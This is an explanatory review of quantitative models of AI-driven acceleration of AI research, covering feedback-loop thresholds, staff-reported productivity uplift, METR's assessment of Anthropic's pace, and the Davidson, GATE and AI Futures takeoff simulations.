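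Simple addition works because A is the only stock that accumulates. Once chips and data accumulate too, the condition becomes the eigenvalue test of the innovation-network model. A wider loop of this kind can run through a single company, whose better models earn revenue that pays for more chips. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company's had, because Anthropic's share was rising. Cunningham and colleagues leave these wider loops out of their calibration because they expect them to be slower than the core loop.

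Whitfill and Wu's earlier results depended on their formula for how labour and chips combine in research. In the new paper, they and their co-authors don't choose a formula, because the right one depends on how much intelligence helps in research and on how AI researchers differ from human ones, and nobody understands either well. Their test needs only the slope at the present point. A company could measure this by giving its researchers a slightly better model and recording how much more they achieve, without knowing what would run short if it had a thousand times the AI labour. But the slope may change as soon as the company moves away from that point.

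### Three numbers to measure

To get from the diagram to data, Cunningham and colleagues assume that all the inputs to research combine into a single research effort. Let u be the percentage by which research effort rises when models become 1 percent more capable, and c the percentage by which capability rises when software becomes 1 percent more efficient. In the notation of Jones's law, progress then accelerates if

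(1 − β) + λ × u × c > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β, which has to be positive, gives

r × u × c > 1

Forethought's criterion, r > 1, is the special case in which u × c = 1, meaning that doubling software's efficiency doubles the research effort it supplies. The new test uses measured values of u and c instead of that assumption, and it applies while people still do much of the work.

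| Term | Data it needs | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| r, the return to research | Growth of software efficiency, divided by growth of research effort | 1 |
| u, the response of research effort to capability | Studies of how much better models speed up whole research projects, or the share of the research budget that goes on running AI | unknown |
| c, the response of capability to efficiency | Benchmark scores of models trained with known amounts of computing power | 6.5 |

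To estimate r, they use a study that found the efficiency of training language models tripled every year. They assume research effort also tripled every year, because staff and computing power for experiments grew at roughly that rate. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives an r of 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. A one-point rise counts as the same percentage gain in capability anywhere on the scale. The value of c is about 6.5, which means each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that a doubling of software efficiency adds the same number.

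### Fifteen percent and nine percent

With r at 1 and c at 6.5, u must be at least 1/6.5 = 0.154, which means research effort must rise by about 15 percent for each ECI point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the feedback would sustain itself if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

To see how far reality is from this, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. The difference is 16 points. They assume that AI gave no clear help with engineering at the start of that period, and staff at Anthropic later reported a fourfold uplift. That works out at

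ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 percent per point. Put differently, the threshold requires research effort to double whenever software efficiency doubles, and the reported uplift implies that it rises by about 48 percent. Passing the test over those 16 points would have taken a nearly twelvefold uplift.

The 15 percent threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of software progress, and each gives a different threshold if research effort still triples every year.

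| Software efficiency grows each year | What the estimate covers | r | Required gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, models at the frontier | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training, the value used | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.10 | 7% |

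In the last row, the reported 9 percent is enough. Research effort is also poorly known. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that effort was growing much faster than threefold. Faster growth would lower r and raise the threshold. The value of c may also be wrong. If better algorithms caused some of the rise in scores that came with larger training runs, 6.5 is too high and the threshold is too low.

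### What a fourfold uplift means

The 9 percent rests on people's estimates of their own productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that their output was about four times what it would have been without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions, and people's poor judgment of such effects.

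One reason for inflated answers is that AI changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) therefore separated the speed of work from its value in its own survey of technical workers. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic cites this as work that would not otherwise have been done, so it added less value than four years of an engineer's time normally would. METR's respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 percent per point over 16 points.

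Code counts are similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions the increase still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

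Even a true fourfold gain in labour would raise research effort less than fourfold, because research also depends on chips. If labour had a weight of one third, effort would rise 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per point.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise in returns. If the first eight points had brought nothing and the last eight the whole fourfold gain, the latest return would be 17 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect returns of this kind to grow, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Newer reports also suggest that returns are rising. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff informally estimate their uplift from internal models at about twelvefold. The rise from four to twelve would exceed the threshold if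 those models were less than about seven points better than the one in the March poll, again assuming that only labour matters.

We can estimate u from a company's spending, without asking anyone. If the company divides its research budget sensibly, u equals the share spent on running AI, multiplied by an exponent for how much capability counts relative to the number of AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues derive an exponent of 0.15 to 0.3 from older studies. At 0.3, the company would pass the test if it spent just over half of its research budget on running AI. At 0.15, it would fall just short even if it spent the entire budget that way. No company has published this share. OpenAI's share must have been 1 percent of research compute or less before it grew a hundredfold, but it could now be almost anything.

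### Narrow and broad capability

If better data put u safely above the threshold, the test would show that software efficiency was accelerating, but not that AI was getting better at everything. The core loop needs only the capabilities that help improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow. The condition does not include broad capability, which determines what AI does for the rest of the economy.

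If growth in software efficiency sped up from 100 to 200 percent a year while the elasticity of broad capability with respect to efficiency fell from 0.5 to 0.1, growth in broad capability would drop from 50 to 20 percent a year. This could happen if better algorithms were enough to make AI superhuman at speeding up training code, where it can measure the effect of every change within minutes, but other skills depended on data that accumulates slowly.

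Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They would expect it in software, games and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It might also spread to fields where checking is harder, because a system optimizing only for benchmark scores could find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples.

### Spurts of growth in one component

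AI may also be much better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose that training consists of two necessary processes whose computing costs add up, so that overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI improves only the second process, and A₁ stays at 1.

| A₂ | Overall efficiency A | Gain in A from a 1 percent gain in A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50% |
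| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01% |

A hundredfold improvement in the second process doesn't quite double overall efficiency, because the first process then uses nearly all the resources.

The loop can pass the test by a wide margin at the start of such a spurt. Suppose β is 1 for the second process, and a 1 percent gain in overall efficiency makes that process's improvements come 4 percent faster. The loop's strength starts at 4 × 0.5 = 2, twice the threshold. The second process accelerates until it is three times as efficient, when the loop's strength has fallen to 4 × 0.25 = 1. Overall efficiency stops accelerating earlier, because each gain in the second process adds less to it than the one before. This happens when A₂ reaches 1.5, and training is only 20 percent more efficient than at the start.

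Natural ceilings have the same effect. If the low-level programs that run on the chips already use half of the chips' theoretical capacity, AI can at most double their efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where checking an idea takes few resources, such as in making models run faster, and smaller boosts for new architectures. A new generation of AI may start another spurt if it can work on the component that held back the last one.

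### Algorithms that need larger training runs

The usual way to measure software progress is to assume that capability is C = A × T, where T is training compute, and to credit A with whatever T does not explain. But some algorithms pay off only at large scale. An appendix to the paper considers an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

With T at 10, increasing A from 1 to 10 raises C from 10 to 100 under both formulas. Increasing A further to 1,000 raises C to 10,000 under the first formula but leaves it at 100 under the second, where the better algorithms go unused until the company can afford larger training runs. With T at 1,000, the same algorithms would give a C of one million.

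Measurements made while A is below T cannot distinguish the two formulas, so a local test could pass just before progress stopped. Most of the gain from past innovations was found to depend on larger training runs, which makes something like the second formula a serious possibility. Cunningham and colleagues offer another reading of that evidence. Companies expected ever more computing power, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that exploit it, and they could not have tested algorithms for runs they could not afford. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers might instead look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do, though no leading company has ever tried this.

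### The apples within reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, question whether AI's contributions add up in the way the core loop requires. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them eventually, while AI agents pick faster but reach only the lower ones. If h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, and a and b measure the search effort of agents and people, the share left on the tree is

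h × e^(−a−b) + (1 − h) × e^(−b)

If h is 0.6 and people have not started, agents with a search effort of 3 leave 43 percent of the apples. Doubling their effort removes only another 3 percentage points, because the remaining 40 percent hang too high for them to reach. When people then take over, each unit of their effort removes the same fraction of what is left as it would have without the agents, so progress jumps ahead once and then continues at its old pace.

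This behaviour is hard to represent with a single stock of technology, A. Two training programs can be equally efficient even though agents tuned the settings of one and people redesigned the other. The next agent will find many improvements to make in the redesigned program and very few in the tuned one, but a model that records only A treats them as identical.

A public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible offers some support. One human idea, a new optimiser called Muon, cut the training time by 21 percent, while two contributions made with AI cut it by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent. In a later METR experiment on the same task, agents found cheap gains at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept making progress, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement.

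However, each new generation of agents can reach improvements that the previous one could not. Anthropic gives every new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. Cunningham and Shetty predict both rapidly diminishing returns for a single AI model and large jumps between models. In their model, agents grow taller by picking apples, and the process sustains itself if each gain in height brings enough new apples within reach to produce a larger gain next time. That depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the current agents' reach, which nobody can tell in advance.

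### A year at twice the pace

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic provides evidence about the whole process. METR spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Overall, it concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

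Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. He also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, among other parts, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

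The estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so it is evidence about narrow capability. It still surprised people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic has its own threshold for such acceleration, which Cotra explains is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's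 Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. At the start of November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed it.

### Faster without being self-sustaining

Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast progress is. Cunningham and colleagues test whether progress would keep accelerating with outside inputs held constant, so a company can cross Anthropic's threshold and still fail their test.

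A single jump in research effort is enough to produce a fast year. Suppose that software efficiency, training compute and research effort all tripled every year, that efficiency and compute contributed equally to capability, and that λ and β are both 1. At the start of year 1, AI multiplies research effort by ten. It provides no further boost after that, and effort goes back to tripling every year.

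| Year | Growth in software efficiency | Growth in capability, relative to the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 1 | 21-fold | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3.9-fold | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.2-fold | 1.03 |

The first year reproduces METR's 1.9 without any continuing feedback. The pace then falls back because a year of fast progress uses up the easier ideas. To hold the first year's pace, research effort would have to grow 21-fold every year. Cotra makes the same point about Anthropic, where the number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing to prevent a slowdown. She estimates that the uplift to labour must now be around tenfold, which happens to match the jump in the example, although her figure applies to labour alone.

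Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still make progress faster for as long as the company keeps adding people and chips. With the reported 9 percent per point, the three terms multiply to 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, which fails the test. But after all the rounds of feedback, each 1 percent of software progress that comes from added people and chips becomes 2.3 percent, so software would improve more than twice as fast as it would without the loop. Progress would fade if the company stopped adding people and chips. Anthropic has never held its chips and staff constant, so we can't tell from its record what would happen if it did.

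The acceleration also makes the test harder to apply. Dividing the growth of technology by the growth of research effort gives r only while technology grows at a steady rate, and METR found that the rate has changed. Cunningham and co-authors list measuring r under these conditions as future work.

It is easier to measure how much research effort rises with capability. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to researchers' productivity. A company could give some teams its newest model and others an older one. If the models were one point apart, the trial would have to distinguish a gain of 9 percent from one of 15 percent, which would take a great many teams. If they were five points apart, the corresponding gains would be about 54 and 116 percent, which would be easier to tell apart.

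## Davidson's compute-centric model and Epoch AI's GATE as full simulations

A company that ran such a trial would learn how strong its feedback is now, but not what would happen over the following years. Modellers can explore that by writing rules for investment, chips, software, automation and production, and having a computer apply them year by year. Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, developed such a simulation in 2023, and Epoch AI programmed it. Epoch AI later released its own simulation, which Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues describe in *GATE* (2025).

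### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. It weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably hand the task to AI within a year if they made this a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. For example, an AI that translates as well as any professional does not automate translation if the world's chips can run only a few copies.

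This definition has no threshold like r > 1. If AI ever becomes able to do all cognitive tasks, a takeoff occurs, and only its length is uncertain. The definition also doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the AI, which regulation could keep out of the economy for decades. Davidson therefore adds economic measures, such as the time it takes world economic growth to rise from 5 to 20 percent a year, but trusts those forecasts less. In his growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay the same.

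The simulation works through a chain of modules. Investors spend money on training, hardware research lowers the price of computing, and software research gets more out of each calculation. Together these determine the effective compute of the largest training run, which is its physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

effective compute = dollars spent × calculations per dollar × software efficiency

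More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks. AI then contributes more to output and to research on hardware and software, which makes the next training run larger. The simulation repeats these steps until AI can do every cognitive task.

### Dividing the gap by the speed

Davidson also gives an approximation that needs no computer:

length of takeoff = gap in effective compute / speed of crossing it

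The gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all tasks than AI that can do 20 percent of them. In Davidson's worked example, using 2020 algorithms, a weaker AI takes 10³⁰ calculations to train and one that can do everything takes 10³⁶, so the gap is six orders of magnitude. Spending grows at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year, and calculations per dollar and software efficiency each grow at 40 percent. The rates add up to 110 percent, or 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap takes about 13 years.

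Davidson's best guess for the gap between 20 and 100 percent is four orders of magnitude, though he would not be surprised by one or eight. The table applies several speeds to these gaps. The two slowest come from an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which Davidson's framework extends.

| Basis for the speed | Orders of magnitude a year | Years to cross 1 | Years to cross 4 | Years to cross 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
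| Cotra's forecast, once training costs 1 percent of US output | 0.26 | 3.8 | 15 | 31 |
| Cotra's forecast, before then | 0.36 | 2.8 | 11 | 22 |
| Davidson's worked example | 0.48 | 2.1 | 8 | 17 |
| Trends in training compute and algorithms | 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 9 |
| Speed that makes a gap of 4 take three years | 1.33 | 0.75 | 3 | 6 |

The last row corresponds to the simulation's main result. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson predicted a takeoff of about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Dividing his best-guess gap by the speed in Cotra's forecast would give a takeoff of 11 years.

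The approximation still holds, because distance divided by average speed always gives the time taken. But the average speed depends on how much investors increase their spending and how much AI helps with research, and working those out requires the simulation.

Existing trends would account for much of the difference. The *GATE* paper puts growth in training compute at five orders of magnitude a decade and progress in algorithms at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which together give the 0.9 in the table. At that speed, the crossing takes 4.4 years without extra help from AI. It would take three years if the speed started at 0.9 and rose by the same percentage with each order of magnitude, ending at about 2.3 times its initial value. A three-year takeoff therefore needs only moderate feedback, provided spending on training keeps growing as it has.

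### What the gap rests on

No one has measured the gap, so Davidson estimates it from analogies. In the board game Go, about 2,800 Elo points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world. Each doubling of training compute raised AlphaGo's rating by 300 to 700 points, so one to three orders of magnitude more compute would cover the human range. Studies of people suggest that a 10 percent larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. If AI models improved with size at the same rate, two orders of magnitude more training compute would add about 110 points, enough to cross the gap.

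Both comparisons probably make the gap too small, because AI is much better at some tasks than at others. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do. An extrapolation of language models' test scores, which allows for some of this variation, put four to five orders of magnitude between the first and the last benchmark on which the models would score 90 percent. Davidson lowered the figure to three because newer training methods use computing power better, then raised it to five because real jobs vary more than benchmarks do.

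Practical obstacles could narrow the gap. Suppose there are 100 basic tasks, each job needs 90 of them, and a firm can use AI in a job only once AI can do 80 of those 90. Firms would automate little while AI learned the first several dozen tasks, and then automate most jobs at nearly the same time.

Davidson considers the gap the second most important of the very uncertain inputs, after the computing power needed to train AI for all tasks. His best guess for the gap falls to two or three orders of magnitude if that training takes only 10³⁰ calculations, and rises to five or six if it takes 10³⁸ or more. At 1.33 orders of magnitude a year, these gaps would take about two and four years to cross.

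Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes 10,000 runs of the simulation with different inputs, a second set of runs with more aggressive assumptions about the computing power needed, and a ranking of the inputs by importance. Epoch AI calls the ranking superficial, and a variance-based analysis like Tadepalli's would be more thorough.

The simulation also links takeoff speed to timing, which the approximation does not. For a given amount of computing power needed for full automation, a larger gap means AI starts helping with research earlier. The takeoff is then slower, but AI that can do everything arrives sooner. People who hope for a slow takeoff because it leaves more time to prepare may therefore get less time overall.

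### GATE's 37 inputs

GATE covers the whole world economy from 2025. Its main tables list 37 inputs, such as the size of the labour force and the maximum efficiency of chips. It also has optional settings for uncertainty, workers who cannot change tasks, and investors who ignore the benefits their research brings to others.

| Part of the model | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Hardware and software research | Efficiency grows in proportion to spending^λ × efficiency^(−β), and more slowly near a ceiling |
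| Chips | New chips add to the stock, 30 percent of which fails each year |
| Automation | The share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of effective compute |
| Production | Output = a constant × effective labour^0.65 × capital^0.35 |
| Investment | A planner divides output between consumption, capital, chips and the two kinds of research |

The planner also divides effective compute between training, which lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and running AI workers on the tasks it can already do. Giving a model more computing time per task can partly replace training. At the default settings, the extra time helps at most as much as making the training run about 300 times as large.

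In GATE, AI starts out doing 10 percent of tasks. Full automation takes about 3 × 10³⁶ calculations of effective compute, or 10³⁴ calculations in training if each task gets the maximum computing time. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10²⁵. Automation begins to rise once training runs are about 230 times that size, and each further tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points. The gap between automating the first new task and the last is therefore about six orders of magnitude, compared with four in Davidson's model.

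### A σ of 0.61 until the last task

Tasks in GATE are complements. The default σ is 0.61, roughly in the middle of the range of 0.45 to 0.87 that GATE draws from studies of the whole economy. The table shows the limit that human tasks set on effective labour at different values of σ when AI can do 90 percent of tasks. The limit is expressed as a multiple of what people could do without AI.

| σ | Workers move freely to the remaining tasks | Workers cannot change tasks |
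|---|---|---|
| 0.17, the lowest that GATE allows | 16 | 1.6 |
| 0.61, the default | 350 | 35 |
| 0.83, the highest | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

The choice of σ matters a great deal when AI can do only 90 percent of tasks. But if effective compute rises another 4.6-fold, AI can do the last 10 percent too, and the limit disappears. The *GATE* paper also finds that the movement of workers usually has only a modest effect on the overall path of growth, even though it changes the limit tenfold here. Weak links delay growth in GATE but cannot stop it, because every task becomes automatable with enough computing power. Someone who thinks that people will always have to do some essential tasks would reject this assumption, whatever the value of σ.

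### Investment as a result

Davidson's worked example uses an assumed growth rate for spending, while in GATE spending depends on its expected returns, which economists call endogenous investment. GATE's planner knows the whole future course of automation and chooses the spending plan that maximizes welfare over time, discounting future welfare by 5 percent a year.

For a planner of this kind, economic theory gives a simple rule. The last dollar invested should earn

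return = discount rate + η × growth rate of consumption per person

Here η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and GATE sets it at 1.45. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the planner invests until the return falls to about 8 percent. If it grows by 30 percent, the planner stops once the return falls to 48.5 percent, because people will soon be much richer and will value extra consumption less. The prospect of fast growth therefore raises both the return on investment and the return the planner demands.

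The planner's optimal investment is still very large. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts it at $25 trillion for 2025, or 23 percent of the world output that GATE assumes. It is this high because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and fully automated AI could capture much of that. Actual investment is far smaller. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of the country's GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent.

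In GATE, chip costs rise steeply when production expands quickly, so the number of new chips grows much more slowly than spending. At the default settings, producing chips equal to 30 percent of the stock, just enough to replace those that fail, costs 2.3 times what it would without this friction. The multiplier rises to 10 for new chips equal to the whole stock and to 100 for three times the stock. By GATE's cost formula, raising chip spending from its starting level of $200 billion a year to $25 trillion would buy only about 4.3 times as many new chips in the first year.

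Users can make investors unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do. In an example from Epoch AI's documentation, investors see a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at half of all tasks, a 30 percent chance that it will stop at 80 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it will reach 100 percent. They invest less at first and become more confident as AI passes each level. Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025* says that even with such doubts, the economy reinvests over a fifth of its yearly output in AI. But automation in GATE always reaches the highest level that investors consider possible. They can miss an opportunity but never lose money by expecting too much, so the setting does not show what happens after a bubble.

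Another setting reduces the benefit that the planner expects from research. Its default value is 8, which means the planner treats each dollar of research as an eighth of a dollar. But with λ at 0.14, this lowers the expected gain from the next dollar by only about a quarter, which is a small correction if most of the benefits of research go to others.

### The feedback behind the runs

The innovation-network sum helps explain why GATE predicts so much growth. Suppose AI can do every task and both hardware and software are still far from their ceilings. In the long run, 1 percent more output pays for 1 percent more chips. Under the paper's defaults, 1 percent more research spending also makes hardware 1.8 percent and software 0.44 percent more efficient. AI labour then rises by about 3.3 percent, and so does output once ordinary capital has caught up. The threshold is 1, and chips alone reach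 it, so any gain from research puts the sum above it. Epoch AI concluded from GATE that explosive growth may occur in a wider range of scenarios than it had expected, but full automation in the model practically guarantees feedback this strong.

The acceleration ends because returns to research shrink as the two technologies approach their ceilings. This brings the sum back to 1 and growth to a steady rate. Heat also eventually limits the total amount of computing.

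A software explosion on a fixed stock of chips, the kind Forethought studies, is almost impossible in GATE because of a modelling choice and one uncertain exponent. GATE makes software research depend on spending and does not count AI researchers separately, so better AI speeds up research only by making the world richer. The exponent on spending, λ, is 0.14, so ten times the spending makes software progress 38 percent faster. That value comes from an exponent of 0.4 for computer chess, multiplied by 0.35 because extra spending partly drives up prices. This reduction seems too large once AI does the research, since GATE already accounts for the rising cost of chips elsewhere.

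GATE also leaves out AI's effect on research in the rest of the economy, such as medicine or manufacturing, which the paper acknowledges may make its results too conservative. One reason is that including this effect would make growth hyperbolic under many settings, and the planner cannot easily compare plans that all lead to infinite consumption.

### Which inputs matter most

The *GATE* paper lists highly uncertain inputs, namely the computing power needed for automation, the cost of expanding the stock of chips and the benefits that research brings to others, but leaves users to test how much each one matters. A hand calculation gives a rough estimate of the effect of the inputs that determine the distance to full automation. It assumes that effective compute keeps growing by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, whereas in GATE the planner can change the pace.

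| Setting changed, with the others at their defaults | Orders of magnitude left at the start of 2025 | Years at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 9 |
| Full automation needs 10³³ calculations | 4.8 | 5 |
| Full automation needs 10⁴¹ calculations | 12.8 | 14 |
| Extra computing time replaces training one for one | 5.8 | 6 |
| Extra computing time replaces training at a quarter of that rate, in orders of magnitude | 9.6 | 11 |

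In GATE, as in Davidson's model, the computing power needed for full automation has the largest effect. GATE takes its default for this requirement from Cotra's forecast, which compares AI with the human brain and evolution. The size of the gap determines when automation begins. With the smallest gap in GATE's range, AI takes over no new tasks until training runs are about 10,000 times as large as at the start of 2025, while with the largest gap, automation was already rising at the start of 2025.

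A test such as r > 1 would leave out these inputs. If full automation took 10⁴¹ calculations instead of 10³³, the feedback afterwards could be equally strong, but the explosion would come nine years later, assuming a constant pace of progress.

A criterion also leaves out data and the time chips need to exchange information, as does GATE. Its paper cites evidence that delays in moving data could severely restrict training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ physical calculations. At the default settings, full automation takes a run of 10³⁴ calculations, or 10³⁰ physical calculations if software had already become 10,000 times as efficient. GATE may therefore reach full automation with training runs that are very hard to carry out.

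### Checking a result with 800 unknowns

GATE outputs dates, the amount and type of investment, the growth of consumption and the order in which these change. Users can test policies, such as a tax on chips or a limit on training runs. It does not output wages, prices or interest rates, because it has a planner instead of markets to assign workers and capital. This makes it harder to compare the model with current data, since interest rates and share prices already reflect what investors expect.

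To find the best plan, GATE chooses five numbers for each of 160 years and keeps adjusting all 800 as long as welfare rises. It may stop at a plan that is better than all similar ones but worse than a very different one. To check for this, GATE solves the problem again with far fewer choices. If the simpler plan turns out better, the main result cannot be the best plan. Epoch AI also advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and see whether it persists, and warns that the exact numbers in the results are much less reliable than the general pattern.

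Mistakes are easier to miss in a model with so many inputs. The paper gives the highest possible software efficiency as 10,000 times the current level in a table and 100,000 times in the text. The same table lists λ for software as 0.0625, which is outside the range printed beside it, while the text gives 0.14. For hardware, the paper's exponents imply a return to research spending of 1.8, but the online documentation gives 5.2. The sum above stays far greater than 1 with either figure, but finding out how much the choice changes the date of full automation requires running the simulation.

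In their paper on the innovation network, Davidson and co-authors (2026) argue that GATE's richness makes it impossible to isolate the feedback loops. A user could switch off software research and compare the two runs, but the planner would move the money to chips or something else. The difference between the runs would then reflect both the strength of the software loop and the planner's ability to compensate for its absence. In the analytical model, investment shares stay constant, so each loop has a separate term.

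GATE models the loops together because investment depends on the expected returns from automation, and automation depends on investment. A forecast of AI that takes spending as given can miss a surge in investment, and the AI progress funded by that surge can be missed by an economic model that takes AI progress as given. In *GATE review*, Golub considers the combination of AI development, automation and economic growth the model's main contribution.

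GATE is the better tool for a government that wants to know whether a tax on chips would delay automation, because the answer depends partly on how the planner shifts spending in response. The planner's ability to shift spending also makes it harder for a researcher to isolate whether software could sustain an explosion by itself.

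## The AI Futures Model and METR's shorter version

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a 33-parameter simulation by the forecasters who had published the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027* earlier that year. Thomas Kwa of METR built and wrote up a version with 8 parameters in about 15 hours, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Comparing the two models' forecasts helps show how much detail such a simulation needs. The forecasts agree fairly well on when AI will automate AI research, but they differ on what happens afterwards because Kwa's model leaves out research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

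### From coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model forecasts the dates of five milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace its researchers too, with taste equal to the best of them |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median |
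| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between them and the median professional |

The model estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive by extending METR's trend in time horizons until they reach a chosen length, such as three years of work at 80 percent reliability. The forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If the next doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

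Until then, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The curve's ceiling is 105 percent, so the share reaches 100 percent at a finite level of effective compute. Coding tasks are strong complements, with a σ of 0.33. A hundred times as many coders get only about ten times as much done. Coding labour and computing power then combine to produce a flow of experiments, with a σ of about 0.87 between them, so computing power becomes the bottleneck as coding labour becomes abundant.

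Taste multiplies the value of those experiments:

research effort = taste × flow of experiments

In the model, the best human researchers get 3.7 times as much out of an experiment as the median researcher. AI systems with even better research taste could keep raising research effort without more chips.

### When better taste is enough

Let m be the percentage by which taste improves when software becomes 1 percent more efficient. If the flow of experiments stays constant, Jones's law makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(m−β), so progress accelerates if

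m > β

The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. It is Forethought's condition with m in place of λ: better software supplies better judgement instead of more researchers. Each doubling of taste takes

2^(β/m − 1)

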